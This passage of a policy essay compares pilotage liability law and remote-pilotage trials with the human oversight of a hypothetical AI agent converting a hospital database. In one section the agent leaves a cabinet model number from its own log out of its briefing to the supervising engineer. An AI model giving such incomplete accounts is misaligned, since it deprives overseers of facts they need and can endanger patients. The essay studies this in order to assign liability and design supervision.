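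None of the four rules gives the engineer enough financial reason to make the most valuable check, but the risk of losing a licence might. Suppose losing it would cost the engineer $500,000 in future earnings. If the authority withdrew the licence after every negligent accident, the check would be worth $250 to the engineer, slightly more than it costs. If the authority discovered the negligence only half the time, the check would be worth $125 and the engineer would probably skip it. In this example, reliable investigation does more to make the engineer careful than any of the four payment rules.

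The operator should therefore probably pay patients in full, while the authority investigates the accident and decides what happens to the engineer's licence. The operator should be able to recover part of the money from the hospital, but not from the engineer, if the hospital's choices contributed to the accident. For example, the hospital should share the cost if it had moved the cabinets without updating its equipment register.

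### If the agent left out a fact

Suppose the agent had rehearsed the conversion on the duplicate database, and its log showed an unfamiliar model number for two cabinets on the adult ward, but the agent left this out of its briefing. If told, the engineer would probably have recognised the number and remembered the move.

If only the engineer can be liable, patients may now do even worse. A court might find that the engineer reasonably relied on the briefing and so wasn't negligent, in which case the patients would get nothing. If it found the engineer negligent, the engineer would lose $200,000 over an omission by the company's agent, which is the kind of outcome Elish warns about.

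If the operator pays, with or without a small contribution from the engineer, patients still recover $10 million and don't have to prove whose fault it was. Because the agent left out the model number, the engineer should pay nothing if they had no other way to know it. The company also has a strong reason to find out why its agent left the number out, because copies of the agent at other hospitals may have the same fault.

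If the authority pays, it should be able to recover the company's share. If an investigation found the company 70 percent responsible, the authority would pay the patients $10 million and recover $7 million from the company. The Panama Canal's method of reducing the payment would be unfair here because innocent patients would have to recover the rest from the company themselves. The 1910 convention has a better model for deaths and injuries. When two ships share the blame, the UK Treaty Series text makes each liable to the victim for the whole amount, and a ship that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the other.

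Under the *Pilotage Act 1987*, a master also commits an offence by failing, without reasonable excuse, to tell the pilot about a known defect or peculiarity of the ship that might materially affect its navigation. The word "known" would be hard to apply to an AI agent. The model number was in the agent's log, but lawyers could dispute whether the agent knew what it meant. A handoff rule should instead cover any relevant fact in the agent's records at the time of the briefing.

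Failing to tell an expert something matters less if the expert already knows it. In 1941, the steamship *Tower Field* ran aground at Workington, in north-west England, under a compulsory pilot. The harbour authority had supplied a plan for the official chart showing a depth and width it hadn't maintained. According to the CML CMI Database, the Court of Appeal found for the shipowner by a majority because the authority's failure to pass on crucial information had led the pilot to set the wrong course.

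The authority appealed. The headnote to the House of Lords' *Tower Field (Owners) v. Workington Harbour and Dock Board* (1950) records that the pilot knew about the silt and the misleading beacons and had relied on their own judgement. Lord Porter, quoted by Woonings, said that an owner responsible for a compulsory pilot's faulty navigation must bear the damage to their own ship as well as to other people's property.

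The maintenance company could make a similar argument if the engineer had helped to move the two cabinets. The engineer would then have known the fact without the agent's briefing. That shouldn't reduce what the patients receive, but it could change how the company and the hospital divide the bill. The hospital's log should therefore record what the agent and the engineer told each other, including what the engineer said about the cabinets.

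## What pilots say about remote work and autonomous ships

The court rulings on who pays for a pilot's mistakes mostly involved pilots on the bridge. Pilotage services in northern Europe are now testing whether pilots can do the same job from shore, using screens. Pilots on board already use screens for much of their work, and people in shipping disagree about how this affects their skill.

### Portable units and the view from the window

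A portable pilot unit combines a pilot's own sensors, including a very precise form of satellite positioning, with a chart display. IMPA's *R-Pilot Phase 2 Report* (2025) gives its heading accuracy as 0.01 degrees, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 degrees for the ship's compass. On a 300-metre ship, a heading error of 0.3 degrees misplaces the stern by about 1.6 metres, while an error of 0.01 degrees misplaces it by about 5 centimetres. The unit also measures the speed of the bow and stern separately, which gives early warning that a passing ship is pulling on the hull. Because the unit doesn't depend on the ship's instruments, the pilot can check one against the other.

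IMPA, the pilots' international association, lists such a unit as critical, meaning that a passage without it "would result in a maritime safety incident". This can't be literally true, because pilots worked for centuries without one. But some ships may now be so large for their channels that nobody could handle them safely by eye. If so, the unit has let pilots take on ships they couldn't handle before, and has made them dependent on it.

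People who sell and use newer navigation tools say the tools sharpen judgement. Torsten Pedersen, a manager at the shipping line CMA CGM, previously helped to install Orca AI, a system that assists officers on watch, on 100 ships at another company, Seaspan. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, his team used the system's data to give captains feedback on their arrivals and departures and saw immediate improvements in safety. Some risky patterns in the data came from pilots' decisions, so the company could discuss specific manoeuvres with the pilots. Pedersen thinks the system helps able, motivated officers but can't replace them. The article gives no figures for the safety improvements, and its other main source is Orca AI's chief executive.

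The opposite worry is that pilots will stop looking outside. IMPA argues that pilotage is resilient because pilots don't rely on any single source of information, and warns that remote systems could lead them to rely on satellite positioning, which an attacker can jam or fake. Lahtinen, Valdez Banda and colleagues (2020) favour remote work in their Finnish study, *Remote Piloting in an Intelligent Fairway*, but they also accept that what a pilot sees around the ship matters most. The pilot of the *Cosco Busan*, who couldn't see the Bay Bridge in the fog, steered towards chart symbols he had misread.

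Neither Pedersen nor IMPA gives data on how pilots' skills change over the years. A pilotage authority could collect some by switching off the portable unit partway through a simulator exercise and timing how long each pilot takes to find the ship's position by eye and radar.

### How a pilot directs a ship from shore

Pilots have guided ships by radio and shore radar since the 1960s. In Rotterdam they still do this for part of the approach, usually so that a pilot can board in calmer water. Portugal allows remote pilotage when the weather makes boarding unsafe, if the master agrees, according to Bouyssou Chen. On the Gironde estuary in France, pilots may do it only in good weather. Portugal's rule spares pilots a dangerous climb up the ladder, while the French rule is presumably meant to keep a pilot on board in bad weather.

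Denmark has a more ambitious system, developed by DanPilot, a public enterprise that provides pilotage, and the equipment maker Danelec. IMPA describes how it works:

1. The ship's voyage data recorder, similar to an aircraft's black box, collects the position, heading, speed, depth, wind, rudder angle and engine settings, along with images of the radar screen.
2. A one-way gateway sends these data ashore, normally by satellite. Nobody can steer the ship through it.
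3. In the control centre, the pilot sees an electronic chart, the radar images and the instrument readings. There is no camera.
4. The pilot gives helm and engine orders through a tablet on the ship's bridge, by voice, video, drawings or set phrases. Written orders stay highlighted until the crew acknowledge them.
5. The crew carry out the orders, and the pilot checks the rudder and engine readings to see that they have.

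The data reach the pilot 5 or 15 seconds late, but pilots told IMPA they need some of the data within 200 milliseconds. At 10 knots, a ship travels about 77 metres in 15 seconds and 1 metre in 200 milliseconds.

If the tablet loses its connection, the remote pilot can use a mobile phone or, with the right licence, VHF radio. If the data stop as well, the pilot has only the crew's description of what is happening. If all communication fails, the ship has no pilot, which would be dangerous and, in a compulsory pilotage area, illegal.

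DanPilot tries to limit this risk by vetting crews. The master and officers attend a session, take an online course with a test, and complete one remote passage with an assessor on board. At least one vetted person must then be on the bridge. But IMPA points out that this standard is lower than the one for an exemption certificate, so the crew couldn't make up for losing the pilot.

### Denmark's trial

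*Denmark first to launch data-driven remote pilotage* (Severin, 2025) announced in May 2025 that DanPilot and Danelec had approval for a trial. Danish rules (Retsinformation, *Bekendtgørelse om forsøg med landbaseret lodsning*) require permission from the Danish Maritime Authority for any trial without a pilot on board. But the Danish Emergency Management Agency approved this trial, presumably because responsibility had moved there.

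DanPilot and Danelec's trial of remote pilotage was to last up to 18 months and include about 50 passages, according to Workboat365's *DanPilot and Danelec to Launch Data-Driven Remote Pilotage*. It covers ships with a draught of less than 13 metres in the Kattegat and the western Baltic, and only passages where pilotage isn't compulsory. The pilots work from a centre in Randers. The companies expect ships to save fuel because they won't have to slow down or change course to pick up a pilot, but they think the system would suit at most 10 percent of DanPilot's work.

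In April 2026, DanPilot was preparing to move remote pilotage from testing to regular use. DanPilot's *Technical Solution for Remote Pilotage Communication and Data Integration* (2026), a public notice of its plan to award Danelec the contract without competition, says the agency had not yet authorised this. DanPilot expected approval later that year. The notice contains no results from the trial.

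Even 50 passages without an accident would be weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an accident rate of up to about 6 percent, whereas large insurance claims involving pilot error occur about once in 60,000 boardings. The trial is better suited to measuring how often the link fails and how often the crew misunderstand an order.

The choice of waters is sensible because a ship there may sail without a pilot, and a remote pilot could be an improvement. In a compulsory area, a remote pilot would replace one on the bridge.

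### The pilots' association's own study

IMPA set out to study remote pilotage in compulsory areas, both for conventional ships and for future ones run from shore or by software. Its partners are the Canadian Coast Guard and Canada's National Centre of Expertise on Maritime Pilotage, with technical advice from the classification society Lloyd's Register. MarineLink's *IMPA to Test Remote Pilotage Solutions* (2024) describes trials planned in three stages: in a simulator, on a Coast Guard ship, and on commercial ships in compulsory waters.

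IMPA needed a system to test, so in November 2024 it invited manufacturers to propose one. Three companies or partnerships responded and one withdrew. Alain Arseneault, who heads the Canadian centre, had expected a lot of interest but said that "this did not materialize", according to Professional Mariner's *Remote pilotage not ready for prime time, report says*. The assessors interviewed each remaining team for a day and compared its system with the tasks that pilots perform, but they didn't test either system on a ship.

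In September 2025, the International Maritime Pilots' Association (IMPA) concluded that neither of two remote pilotage systems was ready for trials in compulsory pilotage areas. One, from the Norwegian company AD Navigation, is meant for mooring tankers offshore and works only if the pilot is within 500 metres of the ship. The other, a Danish system, came closer to being ready but had several gaps.

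| What the pilot needs | What the Danish system provides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A view outside, day and night | No camera | The pilot can't check the position against buoys or landmarks |
| Control of the radar | Images of the crew's radar screen, up to 15 seconds old | The crew choose the range and settings |
| Position data from an independent source | The ship's own sensors | A faulty receiver misleads the crew and pilot alike |
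| Contact with tugs and mooring crews | No clear arrangement | The pilot can't direct berthing |
| A backup as good as the main link | Voice by phone or radio | A failure leaves the pilot with much less information |
| A full record of orders | The tablet system saves only typed messages | Investigators may not be able to reconstruct an accident |

IMPA also lists 31 kinds of information and services that pilots use, and says the Danish system provides 18 of them. The system lacks three of the 15 that IMPA calls critical: control of the radar, precise positioning from a portable unit, and the view from the bridge. IMPA's count is generous in one respect, since it includes the delayed radar images.

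IMPA has a stake in the study's findings. It represents more than 8,000 pilots, according to IMPA's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2025), and only pilots sit on the study's board. Remote work could spare pilots from climbing the ladder, but it could also reduce the number of them that ports need. The scoring also favours existing practice, because the lowest risk grade is for a task where nothing changes. The scale therefore partly measures how new a practice is. Manufacturers could comment on the descriptions of their systems and on the assessors' remarks, but not on the final risk grades.

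DanPilot told the assessors that its system was designed for passages between ports, not for work inside them. It preferred that the study not test the system independently on the St. Lawrence River. So IMPA marked the system down partly for failing at work it wasn't designed to do, and IMPA acknowledges that its verdict doesn't apply to the Danish trial.

The gaps are still convincing because most don't depend on how anyone scores them. For example, a pilot can't use tugs to berth a ship without being able to talk to them.

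IMPA (2025) issued a second invitation that November. Under its guidance, manufacturers must now make a claim about each task and support it with an argument and evidence. IMPA planned to assess the new proposals in the second quarter of 2026.

### What six pilots and ten investigators said

*From Ship to Shore* (Sharma, Praetorius and colleagues, 2025) is a study from Chalmers University of Technology and other Nordic institutions. It reports interviews with six pilots who were training for remote work at a Scandinavian port in late 2024. They had been pilots for an average of nearly 12 years. The sample is small, but it included every qualified remote pilot at the port.

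Several pilots worried that they couldn't tell a change in the ship from a fault in the data. One said that a pilot on board notices a rising wind at once, while a pilot ashore takes time to work out what has happened. The same pilot said that a ship that is hard to steer early in a passage may have a small rudder and cause trouble later, which would be difficult to notice from shore. When something looked wrong, one pilot's remedy was to ask the captain whether the reading was correct, but that makes the pilot depend on the person whose mistakes they are there to catch.

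A pilot who watched a number refresh every five seconds complained of tunnel vision and said, "I am not using my whole set of skills." Sharma and colleagues conclude that remote work turns piloting from a proactive task into a reactive one. They suggest that pilots alternate between ship and shore to keep their skills and local knowledge.

Some of these problems have technical solutions. The pilots wanted to see exactly what the crew saw, in real time, and cameras with a faster link would provide much of that. One mining-automation expert interviewed by Bouyssou Chen said that smell was the only sense machines couldn't yet replace. But mines can choose the sensors on their own machines, whereas a pilot has to work with whatever equipment each ship has.

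Bouyssou Chen also asked ten accident investigators from eight countries what they thought of remote pilotage. One said that air traffic controllers already give binding instructions from the ground, so ships could in theory work the same way. But this investigator doubted that a remote pilot would see a developing situation in time, and said the pilot would miss the warnings lookouts call out on the bridge. Another suspected that the push for remote work had more to do with money than with pilots' safety. A third thought the pilot should always have the final say on whether to work remotely.

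These are opinions, since nobody had a record of accidents under modern remote pilotage to study. They are still useful because investigators spend their careers finding out why crews and pilots misunderstood each other. IMPA also worries that a master and pilot who can't meet face to face may find it harder to build trust quickly. Meeting in person doesn't guarantee trust, though, as the silent master of the *Cosco Busan* showed.

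### Ladders, fees and too few pilots

The strongest argument for remote pilotage is that getting pilots to and from ships kills both pilots and boat crews. About two pilots a year die at work, according to Bouyssou Chen, and the ladder is the most dangerous part of the job. Lahtinen and colleagues describe a December 2017 accident in Finland in which a pilot boat capsized just after dropping off a pilot, killing both people on board.

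If each life is valued at $10 million, two deaths in 3.15 million boardings amount to a loss of about $6 per boarding. Large insurance claims involving pilot error cost about $29 per boarding. On these figures, remote pilotage would do more harm than good if it raised the cost of those claims by more than about a fifth, unless it also saved money elsewhere.

Ports could also make the ladders safer. In July 2026, The Maritime Executive's *Global Competition Launched as Pilot Transfer Non-Compliance Remains at 13%* reported that many boarding arrangements still broke the rules. Refusing to serve those ships until they comply would prevent some of the deaths while keeping pilots on the bridge.

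Remote pilotage might well be cheaper. Lahtinen and colleagues cite a Danish estimate from 2014 that it could cut the direct costs of pilotage by 55 to 60 percent, mainly by doing without pilot boats and outlying stations. But IMPA thinks a busy passage may need an extra officer on the bridge just to handle messages from the shore, and the shipowner would pay for that.

Remote pilotage could also reduce the harm from delays. Lahtinen and colleagues give the example of the *New Carissa*, which anchored off Oregon because bad weather had delayed its pilot. The anchor dragged overnight, and the ship ran aground and broke in two. A pilot ashore might have helped the master choose a safer place to wait.

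Remote work might ease Japan's shortage of pilots, since those who can no longer climb a ladder could keep working. But they couldn't alternate between ship and shore, which is the best remedy for fading skills. A port might be able to employ a few such pilots until they retire. If it trained new pilots entirely ashore, they would have no experience of the bridge to draw on when the data looked wrong.

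### A ship with no crew

The remote systems tested so far depend heavily on the ship's crew, who set up the radar, check the ship's position against landmarks and describe the weather to the pilot. On an autonomous ship with nobody aboard, the pilot would need to get this help another way.

One solution is to put sensors in the waterway. Finland amended its Pilotage Act in early 2019 to allow tests of remote pilotage in specified channels. Lahtinen and colleagues describe a test channel at the port of Rauma that is meant to give the pilot camera views, weather, water depth and the traffic centre's display. Information from the channel doesn't depend on the ship's instruments, so it could fill some of the gaps that IMPA found. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Test activities in Denmark* lists a trial of a drone by DanPilot, which could supply the missing view from above.

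The pilot would still have someone to talk to, because the IMO's code for autonomous ships requires a human master, ashore if necessary. IMPA distinguishes remote navigation, in which operators ashore run the ship, from remote pilotage, in which a licensed pilot directs it. A port could keep these roles separate in at least three ways:

- **The pilot boards.** The ship would need a bridge with working controls and a safe way up the side with no crew to help. The pilot would keep the view and the feel of the ship, and could take over if the link failed.
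- **The pilot sits beside the remote master.** They could talk face to face, but they would share the same screens and would both lose the ship if its link failed.
- **The pilot works from a separate centre.** An independent link and sensors in the channel would let the pilot notice errors in the master's data. This is the most expensive of the remote options.

A port could instead grant the remote master an exemption certificate. That would suit a ferry on one route, but it would remove the independent check. A master who ran ships in ten ports would also need ten certificates.

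*Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes Krogness, where uncrewed vessels navigate themselves and notify navigators ashore when they need support. This escalation is voluntary, so a compulsory pilotage area would still need a fixed line where the pilot takes over.

Pedersen doesn't expect to see uncrewed ships outside trials in his lifetime, because no owner would want one stranded in the Pacific. Help is closer in harbours, so the question of pilotage may come up for small uncrewed vessels on short routes before it does for ocean-going ships.

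### Watching an agent through a screen

The hospital's engineer already works much as a remote pilot does, seeing the database only on a screen. A pilot who moves ashore can no longer feel the wind and the ship's vibration or see the crew's faces, but the engineer sees the same database from home as from the server room. The hospital can also record every command and replay it, which nobody can do with a ship's passage. Most of the objections to remote pilotage therefore don't apply to work done entirely in software.

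One concern about remote pilotage is who controls the view. A remote pilot sees the radar only at the range the crew have chosen, just as an engineer without a separate view of the database sees only what the agent displays. The view must also be current. If the agent converts 100 records a second, a copy of the database that is 15 seconds old is missing 1,500 changes. The engineer can pause the agent until the copy catches up.

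Second, some of the dangers lie outside the software. The microgram cabinets stand on a ward, and the engineer knows about them from working in the hospital. A specialist who watched forty hospitals from an office could see every record in their databases and still miss the cabinets. The Chalmers team's advice to alternate would help too, if the engineer spent some shifts on the wards with the nurses and technicians.

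Remote work also makes it tempting to assign several agents to one expert. In automated mines, one operator can oversee several machines, according to Bouyssou Chen. IMPA wants remote systems to handle many ships at once, but with a pilot assigned to each.

Suppose each agent needs an engineer's full attention a tenth of the time, at random moments. When one agent asks for help, the chance that at least one other already needs the engineer is 10 percent if the engineer has two agents, 34 percent with five, and 61 percent with ten. The real figures would probably be higher, because copies of the same agent installing the same update are likely to run into trouble at the same time.

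How much this matters depends on whether the agents can wait. Ten agents that have stopped between wards, with the cabinets working normally, can wait an hour for an engineer without harming anyone, but two that have each stopped halfway through a ward can't. The health authority could therefore let an engineer supervise several agents but allow only one at a time to convert a ward.
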